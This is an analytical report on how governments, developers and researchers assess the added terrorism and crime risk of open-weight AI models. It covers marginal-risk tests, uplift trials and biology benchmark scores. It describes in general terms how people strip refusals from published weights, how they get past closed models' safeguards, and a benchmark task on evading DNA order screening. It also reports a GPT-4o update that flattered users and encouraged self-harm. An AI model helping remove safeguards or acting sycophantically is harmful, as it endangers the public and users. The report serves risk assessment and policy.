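# Open-weight AI models, terrorism and crime: what the risk assessments measure

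## What open-weight models are and what uplift means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. Examples are DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers its developer controls, and people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. Governments, academics and developers have been trying to estimate how much open-weight models help people who want to commit attacks or crimes.

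The strongest version of the claim that open-weight models aid terrorism and crime begins with a developer publishing a model that handles questions of chemistry, biology or network security about as well as a good specialist. Nobody can then recall it, see what people ask it, or stop someone from removing its refusals. Once one competent person has removed them and posted the result, anyone can download a model that refuses nothing. A terrorist cell or a gang of fraudsters that once had to recruit an expert or go without now has help it could not otherwise have had. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button", and they argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

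The claim makes two points, one about control and one about help. The point about control is mostly right, and anyone can check it by looking at how release works. It is much harder to establish how much a model helps, because that means comparing what people manage to do with it and without it.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights has access to the model's abilities. People often call open-weight models open-source, but most developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses. These licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the terms forbade it.

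Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Whether a safeguard still works after the weights are published depends on whether it is built into them, and many of a closed model's safeguards are not. Filters scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The company monitors accounts for misuse, verifies customers' identities, and can ban a user or patch the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that none of these methods gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the person running the model decides whether to use it. The filter may still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users from misuse.

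Trained refusals are part of the weights, so every copy includes them. People who hold the weights can remove the refusals, however, which produces a stripped model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, so the remaining risk depends on how well that training lasts. The framework is notable partly because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

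Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data. This protection lasts longer than a refusal because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that filtering is ten times as effective as later defences at preventing harmful modification. But Casper and colleagues find that it works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, and they cite one attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, that had no useful effect. A filtered model can also still use hazardous information it finds in a document. Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge, especially in computer security, where attackers and defenders study the same flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot nevertheless deliberately reduced that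 model's ability to write working exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw, before publishing the weights.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delist a model, which hinders casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. In its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, the US telecommunications agency NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7B, which the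 French company Mistral released through a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

A developer cannot take back published weights, but it can widen access gradually before publishing them. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened the model to a wider public through its own service, and published the weights last.

The difference between open and closed models is less sharp than the strong claim suggests. Users of closed models also get round safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Thieves could in principle steal closed weights too, though the report lists no confirmed case as of December 2025. Someone who has the weights of a very large open model may also be unable to use them. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced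 attackers, because running and adapting such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They also warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and pass the result to ordinary users. Those users wouldn't need the skill to remove the safeguards, but they would still need the hardware to run the model. That barrier weakens over time, because models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

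Publication also has benefits. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, hospitals can run one without sending patients' data to a third party, and speakers of small languages can adapt one when no company would build one for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. The balance therefore depends heavily on how capable the open models are. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the general ability that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies with the measure; for example, Epoch AI estimated it at about seven months for visual reasoning in September and six to seven months for cyber ability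 in October.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between closed and open models as useful advance notice. It expects that open models will probably soon be able to do what closed models can do today, without the protections that a closed developer can apply.

### From intent to harm

An attack has to pass through several stages before it harms anyone. Someone must want to do it (intent), work out how (planning), get what it requires (materials), be able to do the technical work (skill), and then act (execution), and the act must have the result the attacker wanted (effect). Security specialists have long divided attacks into stages like these. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the best-known version, the Cyber Kill Chain of the arms company Lockheed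 Martin. It divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and defenders can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

Help with one link therefore matters only to the extent that the link was an obstacle. A good plan does little for a person who cannot get the materials. Much laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A model that can answer every written question may or may not convey that skill.

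No kind of evidence covers the whole chain.

| Evidence | What it observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model's own knowledge and problem-solving, relevant to planning and skill | Any human attacker; materials, execution and effect |
| Refusal tests | Whether the model answers a harmful request | Whether the answer is any use, and everything after it |
| Planning trials | Plans that real people produce | Intent, materials, hands-on skill |
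| Laboratory trials | Hands-on skill of real people | Intent, execution, effect |
| Simulated cyberattacks | Planning, skill and execution on a test network | Intent, and effect on a real victim |
| Risk models | Nothing directly; they join estimates for the separate links | Whatever the estimates get wrong |
| Case reports | Intent and action in real events, sometimes effect | What the attacker would have managed without the model; cases nobody detected |

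Experiments miss intent more than any other link. Researchers recruit volunteers and set them a task, so a trial cannot show whether a model makes more people want to attack, or makes people who already want to attack think it feasible. Case reports do show intent, but researchers cannot rerun the event without the model to see what difference it made.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task because they have the model. Researchers measure it with a human uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who have only a baseline, which may be the internet alone, a closed model, or an open model already in circulation. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond a chosen baseline, so it depends on the same kind of comparison.

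Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A model may help a novice, meaning a participant without training in the field, a great deal and a virologist not at all. Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang read the published safety policies of twelve developers and collected their descriptions of attackers. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Other policies referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers, and a few described no attacker at all. A threat model is a stated account of who attacks, with what means, by what steps and with what result. Without one, a reader cannot tell whose uplift a test has measured.

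Suppose *b* is the share of people who succeed with the baseline and *m* is the share who succeed with the model. Uplift can be measured as the difference *m* − *b*, in percentage points, or as the ratio *m* ÷ *b*.

The same uplift can look large as a ratio and small as a difference. Suppose 1 per cent of people who attempt a task succeed without a model and 4 per cent succeed with it. The ratio is four and the difference is three percentage points, so a journalist could truthfully write either that the model quadruples success or that 96 per cent of people still fail with it. If success rose from 50 to 53 per cent instead, the difference would still be three points, but the ratio would be only 1.06.

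Estimating harm requires the difference in success rates and the number of people who try. A rise from 1 to 4 per cent means 30 more successes among 1,000 attempts, but only 0.3 more on average among ten. The ratio is better for judging how much the model changes an attacker's prospects, but it becomes large and unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 1 per cent against 4 per cent is one person against four, a gap that chance could easily produce. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary internet search. Readers cannot tell from that ratio alone how well either group did.

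A model's effect on one link in the chain can differ from its effect on overall success. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the model helps only with planning and raises the share of people with a workable plan from 10 to 40 per cent. If one in ten people with a workable plan gets through all the remaining links, overall success rises from 1 to 4 per cent. A planning trial would measure a difference of 30 percentage points, while the difference in overall success is three points. Both increases are fourfold, but only because the example assumes that people who needed the model to produce a workable plan do as well afterwards as those who didn't. The people who needed it may well be less skilled. If only one in 30 of them gets through the remaining links, overall success reaches 2 per cent, which is double the original rate rather than four times it.

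### Capability, willingness and harm

Capability is what a model is able to do, and willingness is what it will do when asked. A model may refuse to use a dangerous ability, or comply with every request but give useless answers. The developer of a closed model can reasonably assess the two together, since people use the model with its safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need a stricter standard, based on the most that a well-resourced person could get from the model after altering its weights. Low willingness at release gives little reassurance by that standard, but it still offers some protection against misuse by the many users who, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

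A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so standard tests give only a lower bound on what an altered model could do. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. High capability does not establish uplift, because the same information may be easy to find online, or the user may be unable to act on a correct answer.

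Realised harm is injury or loss that has occurred. Some of it is beyond doubt. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. On mass-casualty attacks, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far. If the models of that time had given large uplift to many people who already wanted to kill, some trace of it should have appeared, so its absence is evidence against the most alarming estimates for those models. It is much weaker evidence against modest uplift to a few people, or against uplift from the far more capable models released since. And because developers can't see what happens on downloaded copies,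 investigators may learn of a model's part in a crime only if they happen to find it on a suspect's computer.

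## The marginal-risk test used by governments and developers

Governments have to make decisions about open-weight models before investigators find one on a suspect's computer, so officials and developers have asked how much a release would add to what people can already do. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden ordered in October 2023, sets out this reasoning most clearly. NTIA based its findings largely on 332 public comments and two public events. The report is dated in some respects, since it discusses models such as Meta's Llama 2 and President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but its way of comparing risks has held up better.

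### How NTIA set up the comparison

Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, a risk counted only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater when a model's weights were public than when they were not, and greater with large AI models than with smaller ones or with ordinary technology such as search engines. If the policy under discussion was a restriction on publishing weights, the risk also had to come from future models and exceed what models already in circulation made possible, because a restriction can do little about models that are already out.

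NTIA described marginal risk in words that translate roughly into a formula. Marginal risk is *R* minus the largest of *C*, *T* and *O*, where *R* is the risk with the new model and the others are the risks already posed by closed models, other technologies and existing open models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 per cent of would-be attackers succeed with a new open model, 1 per cent with a search engine, 2 per cent with older open models, and 3.5 per cent with a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed. The new model quadruples the success rate of someone who had only a search engine, but its marginal risk is just half a percentage point, because a single dangerous alternative is enough to make almost any release look harmless by this measure.

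NTIA chose this test to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. That caveat is sensible, but it is not part of the test. A model no worse than its predecessors has a marginal risk of zero, so any objection to publishing it must rest on other grounds.

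### What NTIA weighed and concluded

One of the two public safety risks NTIA examined was that open weights would help non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Open weights are available to people who could neither build such a model nor get past a closed model's safeguards. But NTIA noted that design information may not be the main obstacle, since someone still has to produce the pathogen or chemical.

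NTIA was less consistent about the evidence. It wrote that the difference between what people could learn about such weapons from open models and what they could learn from closed models or search engines "remains unclear", and cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how language models affect the planning of biological attacks. Shortly afterwards it wrote flatly that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet. NTIA's evidence supported only the first, more cautious claim. The footnote to the second cites no supporting study, only a possible exception, Google's protein-structure program AlphaFold.

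The other risk was that open models would help attackers find and exploit software flaws automatically. NTIA also considered malware and phishing, and thought open models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar tricks. It mentioned that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. But free hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue an existing trend. NTIA called the marginal risk uncertain and expected it to vary with the kind of attack and the attacker's skill.

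NTIA applied the same comparison to benefits, so it did not count a benefit that closed models provide equally well. Besides research and privacy, it counted stronger defence of computer networks, outside checks on developers' safety tests, and the products that smaller businesses could build.

NTIA did not feel able to weigh these benefits against the risks. It concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This was a finding about the state of the evidence, though it can be misread as a finding that open models were safe. Given the lack of evidence, NTIA chose to leave publication unrestricted, partly because a ban would stop outsiders from gathering the missing evidence, and partly because developers in other countries could publish anyway.

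NTIA proposed a monitoring plan instead of restrictions. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign, and plan possible responses. They would then collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, with measures up to restricting access to models. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

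The plan relied heavily on testing closed models. NTIA explained that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive only after release, when a restriction can do little. Testing closed models gives policymakers an early indication of what open models will be able to do later. NTIA called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway". Some of the commenters NTIA quoted in 2024 put it at six to 18 months. Raschka's figure for December 2026 is about three months. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a government that needs a year to make a rule might have had time in 2024 and would probably be too late now.

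### A stricter version from academics

While NTIA was collecting comments, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) broke the same comparison into six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including the attacker and their resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst presents evidence of the risk that open models add and estimates how easily defenders could adapt to it. Finally, the analyst states what is uncertain and what the argument assumes.

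The main difference from NTIA's conditions is the attention given to what defenders can handle. A model that writes flawless phishing emails adds little risk if mail filters catch them no matter who wrote them. Police have limited staff to deal with abuse images, so a flood of synthetic ones adds a lot of risk, even if each image resembles ones that existed before.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each commonly discussed kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study, for example, showed that people could get accurate information about pandemic pathogens from an open model, but the same information was publicly available online. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. However,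 it doesn't establish whether open models increased the risk or left it unchanged.

They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and nobody had shown that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had existed for years, but open image models made the task much easier for non-experts, ran on ordinary laptops, and had already been used to harm people.

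The high rating for images is based on documented incidents, while the low rating for software flaws is based on an absence of incidents in early 2024 and the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption needs to be rechecked with each generation of models. Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta and the Open Source Initiative. This is some reason to treat the low rating with care, though they also reported the high one.

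Biden's order limited NTIA's main analysis to models with at least 10 billion parameters. NTIA acknowledged that people use far smaller models to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, so the official definition left out the models behind the harm with the best evidence.

The framework does not determine whether a model should be published. It has no method for weighing added benefits against added risks, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of. Later research has not closed the gap the framework identified. Casper and colleagues still describe the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unclear, citing Kapoor and colleagues. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives.

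### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

American policy has moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight AI. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists this under the aim of faster innovation, alongside cutting regulation and widening access to computing power.

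The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, returned to security. It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. It addresses cyber risk but does not mention CBRN weapons, the other public-safety risk that NTIA examined. It also does not mention open weights or cite any study.

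Press reports revealed the treatment of open weights two months later. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that, under the new framework, only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are asked to submit them for testing. Open models from American companies are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities leap forward, and that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De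 Facto AI* that it was unclear which models it covered.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence the exemption rests on. It could be defended using NTIA's reasoning. If open models reach each ability some months after closed ones, testing the closed models warns the government, and testing the open ones as well adds little. But this defence works only if somebody acts on the warning, and the reported terms include no such step. It also does not account for the difference in safeguards between a closed model and an open copy of equal ability. And because the framework concerns American models, it leaves out the Chinese developers who publish the best open ones.

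The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in early December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It named lower costs among the benefits.

The European Union does not exempt open models in this way. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Özcan and colleagues say it advises all developers of general-purpose models, open or closed, to adopt core safety measures before release. For open models, the code emphasizes safeguards before publication, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows the size of the marginal risk. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

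The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on the broadest evidence of these official documents, but it reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Its starting point is that AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments may act too early on ineffective measures or too late to prevent harm. The report says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. These companies treated a lack of evidence as a reason for extra protection, whereas NTIA had treated a similar lack as a reason to permit release in 2024. The companies' approach is harder to apply to open models because so few safeguards still work after a model is published.

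### How the baseline decides the answer

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with both closed and open alternatives. Zhang reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model and roughly level with open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. By either comparison, the release seemed to add little. But the best models on that test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. For a novice without AI, the relevant comparison would have been with what they already knew, and the difference might have been very large.

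OpenAI also tested, without reference to rival models, whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b for harm until it reached the level that OpenAI's own safety policy calls "High". METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test's method but not the merits of publishing the weights. An advantage of such a threshold is that it doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger model.

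The AI company Reflection took a different approach with Beam, its first open-weight model. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the company says it applies a marginal-risk framework and checks that the release adds no risk beyond what already exists in the ecosystem. Under its Open Safety Framework, it rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. "Limited" means the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, and does not materially expand the threats people face "relative to comparable open-weight models". For its biological tests, Reflection compared Beam with twelve other models, all of them open.

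"Limited" means that Beam is not materially worse than its peers, not that the danger is small. If all twelve of those models gave terrorists substantial help, a thirteenth that gave the same help would still earn the rating. In the company's own results, Beam came first by 0.3 percentage points on one test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, and scored about 30 points above the reference score for expert biologists. A reader who looked only at the lead over other models would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the lead over experts might be alarming. Neither number measures uplift, which would take a trial with people.

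Reflection's rating may well be correct by the company's own definition, but that definition depends on the word "material", which the company does not quantify. The company also chose the comparison models and assigned the rating itself, though it says outside evaluations supported its conclusions where they applied.

Test scores can also leave out how much a model costs to run. If two models have the same score but one is much cheaper to run, that one is more useful to an attacker. Reflection advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power to run that many models in its class do. Beam is still a very large model, so the saving may matter little to a lone amateur, but it could matter more than a few points on a biology test to a criminal group with a modest budget.

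Tse and colleagues propose deciding how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, with outside audits, one that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them should get only light checks. They add that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody supervises its use. Comparing the two kinds by score alone would miss these differences.

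Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. If every developer compares its models with the open models already in circulation, the least careful developer sets the baseline for all the others.

### The ratchet

A rule that compares each release only with the best open model already available can allow many small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose that 1 per cent of would-be attackers succeed without a model, and that developers publish any model that raises the success rate by less than half a percentage point over the best open model available. If each new release adds 0.4 points, every release passes. After ten releases, the success rate is 5 per cent, and 1,000 attempts produce 50 successes instead of 10.

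If each release adds *d* to the risk and the rule allows an increase of up to *t* per release, every release passes as long as *d* is no greater than *t*. After *n* releases the total increase is *n* times *d*, and the rule puts no limit on *n*. The numbers here are invented, and real progress is uneven, but the argument holds as long as the steps are small and keep going in the same direction.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "boiling frog" scenario. To prevent it, the report said, companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they start comparing models. If the ceiling in the invented example were 3 per cent, the fifth release would just pass and the sixth, at 3.4 per cent, would fail, even though it adds no more risk than each of the five before it.

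Defenders of the marginal test can fairly reply that withholding the tenth model protects nobody if another company has already published an equal one. Attackers can use the other model, so the success rate is 5 per cent whatever the developer decides, and withholding the tenth only deprives legitimate users of it. NTIA made the related point that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model.

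The reply is right about that decision, but it doesn't stop the risk from ratcheting up over successive releases. A developer choosing whether to publish one model should ask what difference that model makes, given what others have already done, whereas a government choosing a rule for all developers should consider the combined effect of the whole series of releases. In the example, withholding the tenth model achieves nothing, but a rule that had stopped everyone at the fifth would have kept the success rate at 3 per cent. It is therefore a mistake for a government to choose a rule by asking what difference a single model makes, or for a developer to present its answer about one model as settling what the rule should be.

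The reply that similar models are already available also holds only if those models match the new one in running cost and ease of modification as well as test scores. It does not justify being the first to release a model at a new level of ability. Even a developer who is sure that others will follow can delay the increase in risk by holding back, and a few months' delay may help if defenders use the time.

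A government's ceiling on total risk does little if developers in other countries keep publishing weights, and NTIA gave this as one of its reasons against American restrictions. That reason is stronger now than it was in 2024 because Chinese companies are ahead in open models. Governments do have some means short of a worldwide agreement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A ceiling on total risk, though, would need the cooperation of the main publishing countries, and in 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models.

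Better defences can also slow the ratchet. If improved screening of orders for synthetic DNA, say, stopped half of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, the 5 per cent in the example would fall to 2.5, and the later releases would stay under the ceiling. The 2025 review makes this argument in general terms. Tse and colleagues build it into their threshold, which a model crosses when its abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use together exceed what society can absorb. They also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, so that risk does not build up unnoticed over a string of individually acceptable releases. But they report that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Doing so requires an estimate of total risk, which is much harder to produce than a comparison of one model with another.

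## Tests of what open models know and can do in biology and chemistry

Any estimate of total risk has to start from what the models can do. The cheapest way to measure that is with an exam, which needs no volunteers or laboratory and which developers can repeat for every new model. Open models now outscore human specialists on several of the biology exams that developers use. How worrying this is depends on how the exams work.

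### How a knowledge test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare models. The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that has written many of the biology benchmarks in use. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory work and are often about why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio chose to test methods that could be used for either medicine or misuse, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

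Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones to score. In an invented example, a question asks why a loaf came out flat and offers five explanations: the yeast was old, the oven door was blue, the dough had no time to rise, the water was hot enough to kill the yeast, and the flour came in a paper bag. The first, third and fourth are right. Someone who picks only the old yeast and the rising time has judged four of the five statements correctly but scores zero, the same as someone who picks only the paper bag.

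An answer earns one point if the test-taker picks all the true statements and no false ones, and nothing otherwise. The final score is the share of questions that earn the point. There are 32 ways to mark five statements true or false, so a random guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent on an ordinary question with four options.

The rule makes everyone look less knowledgeable than they are and exaggerates the differences between them. If every question had five statements and a test-taker's judgements were independent of one another, someone who judged 73 per cent of statements correctly would score about 21 per cent on the test, and someone who judged 88 per cent correctly would score about 53 per cent. An expert who scores 21 per cent may therefore still judge most statements correctly, and a model that scores 52 per cent need not know two and a half times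 as much.

### Thirteen open models and the expert scores

Reflection used the virology test and three other SecureBio tests in its comparison of Beam with twelve other open models. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has the same format as the virology test but concentrates on viruses that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods. World-Class Biology requires written answers to questions that only a few specialists could answer. Each model answered every biology question three times, at its highest reasoning effort and without tools. For chemistry, the company used part of WMDP, an older public benchmark.

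| Test | Questions | Best open model (%) | Beam (%) | Reference score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 21.1 (experts) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 31 (experts) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 33 (experts) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 47.9 | 37.9 | 14 (experts) |
| WMDP, chemistry part | 408 | 78.2 | 62.4 | 25 (guessing) |

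On the pathogen test, all 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, well above the expert reference of 31 per cent. Beam's narrow first place means very little, because with 100 questions and three attempts at each, its lead over GLM-5.2 was one answer out of 300. Beam tied for third on the virology test and came eighth on the other two biology tests. With only about 100 questions, a different selection could easily reorder the models, but it would be unlikely to close a 30-point gap between the models and the experts.

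Answers in World-Class Biology are free text, so a panel of three AI models graded them against a rubric. This is a weakness in the grading, because all three models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) were also among the 13 being tested.

Closed models are not far ahead on these tests. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 56.2 per cent on molecular biology and 53.2 on World-Class Biology. The open model Kimi K3 scored 59.3 and 47.9 in Reflection's results. The comparison is rough because different testers ran the two sets. GPT-5.5 and Beam both scored 52.0 per cent on virology, but these scores are not directly comparable because the models took different versions of the test. GPT-5.5's version had 322 questions, many of which rely on images, while Beam took only the text questions from a later version.

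### The chemistry scores

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four options and one right answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Because a public exam on how to make weapons would help attackers, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. The score is therefore a proxy that should rise and fall with hazardous knowledge but does not measure it directly.

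The 13 open models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent on the 408 chemistry questions. GLM-5.3 scored highest, and Beam was near the lower end. Reflection compares these scores only with random guessing, so the comparison does not show how the models perform relative to chemists.

The models did not write out any reasoning. The software recorded only which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, which may lower the scores of models that do better when they reason step by step. But the questions have been public since 2024, and a model trained on them will score higher than its knowledge warrants. OpenAI deliberately trained one of its own models on the WMDP biology and chemistry questions to try to make it more dangerous, in the study described below. The scores are therefore best read as a rough sign that all 13 models know a good deal of relevant chemistry.

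### What beating the experts establishes

Given these results, it is no longer possible to argue that open models are safe because they lack specialist knowledge of laboratory biology. Li and colleagues point out that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. None of the 13 models now scores low enough on the biology tests to be judged safe on that basis, so the scores offer little reassurance, though they don't prove that the models are dangerous.

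The comparison with experts is also inexact. The pathogen reference of 31 per cent is just above the median score of biologists who each answered a subset of questions matched to their own field, while the models answered all 100. The matching presumably favoured the experts, which makes the models' lead more impressive. Small subsets also make individual scores erratic. SecureBio notes that the only expert to outscore GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology had answered just two questions. "Expert level" also means different things on different tests. It is a mean score on some and a figure near the median on others, and OpenAI has used the 80th percentile of experts for one test and the most common answer in a group of experts for another.

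Practising virologists get experiments to work, yet on average they answer only about a fifth of the test's questions correctly. Success in a laboratory must therefore depend on a lot that the test doesn't measure, so a model that scores 52 per cent isn't necessarily better than a virologist at getting an experiment to work.

The current virology test has 279 questions, but Reflection dropped the 172 that need images, so the results don't cover the visual judgment that laboratory work often requires. The test also supplies the possible explanations, while a novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. Beam gave a wrong or incomplete answer to nearly half the virology questions, and a novice would have trouble telling which answers to trust. Because the test involves no user and no laboratory, it also can't show whether a model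 passes on tacit knowledge.

### From questions to tasks

Test-makers know about this gap. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's effort to go beyond asking "does the model know biology" and test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. That effort produced ABC-Bench, which tests models as agents, giving them software tools and a job that takes many steps.

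In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) set three kinds of task, with up to ten samples of each: designing fragments of DNA, getting DNA designs past suppliers' screening of orders, and programming a laboratory robot. For comparison, they paid biologists with doctorates or similar experience to do the same tasks without AI, in at most five hours each. Between 9 and 13 biologists completed each task.

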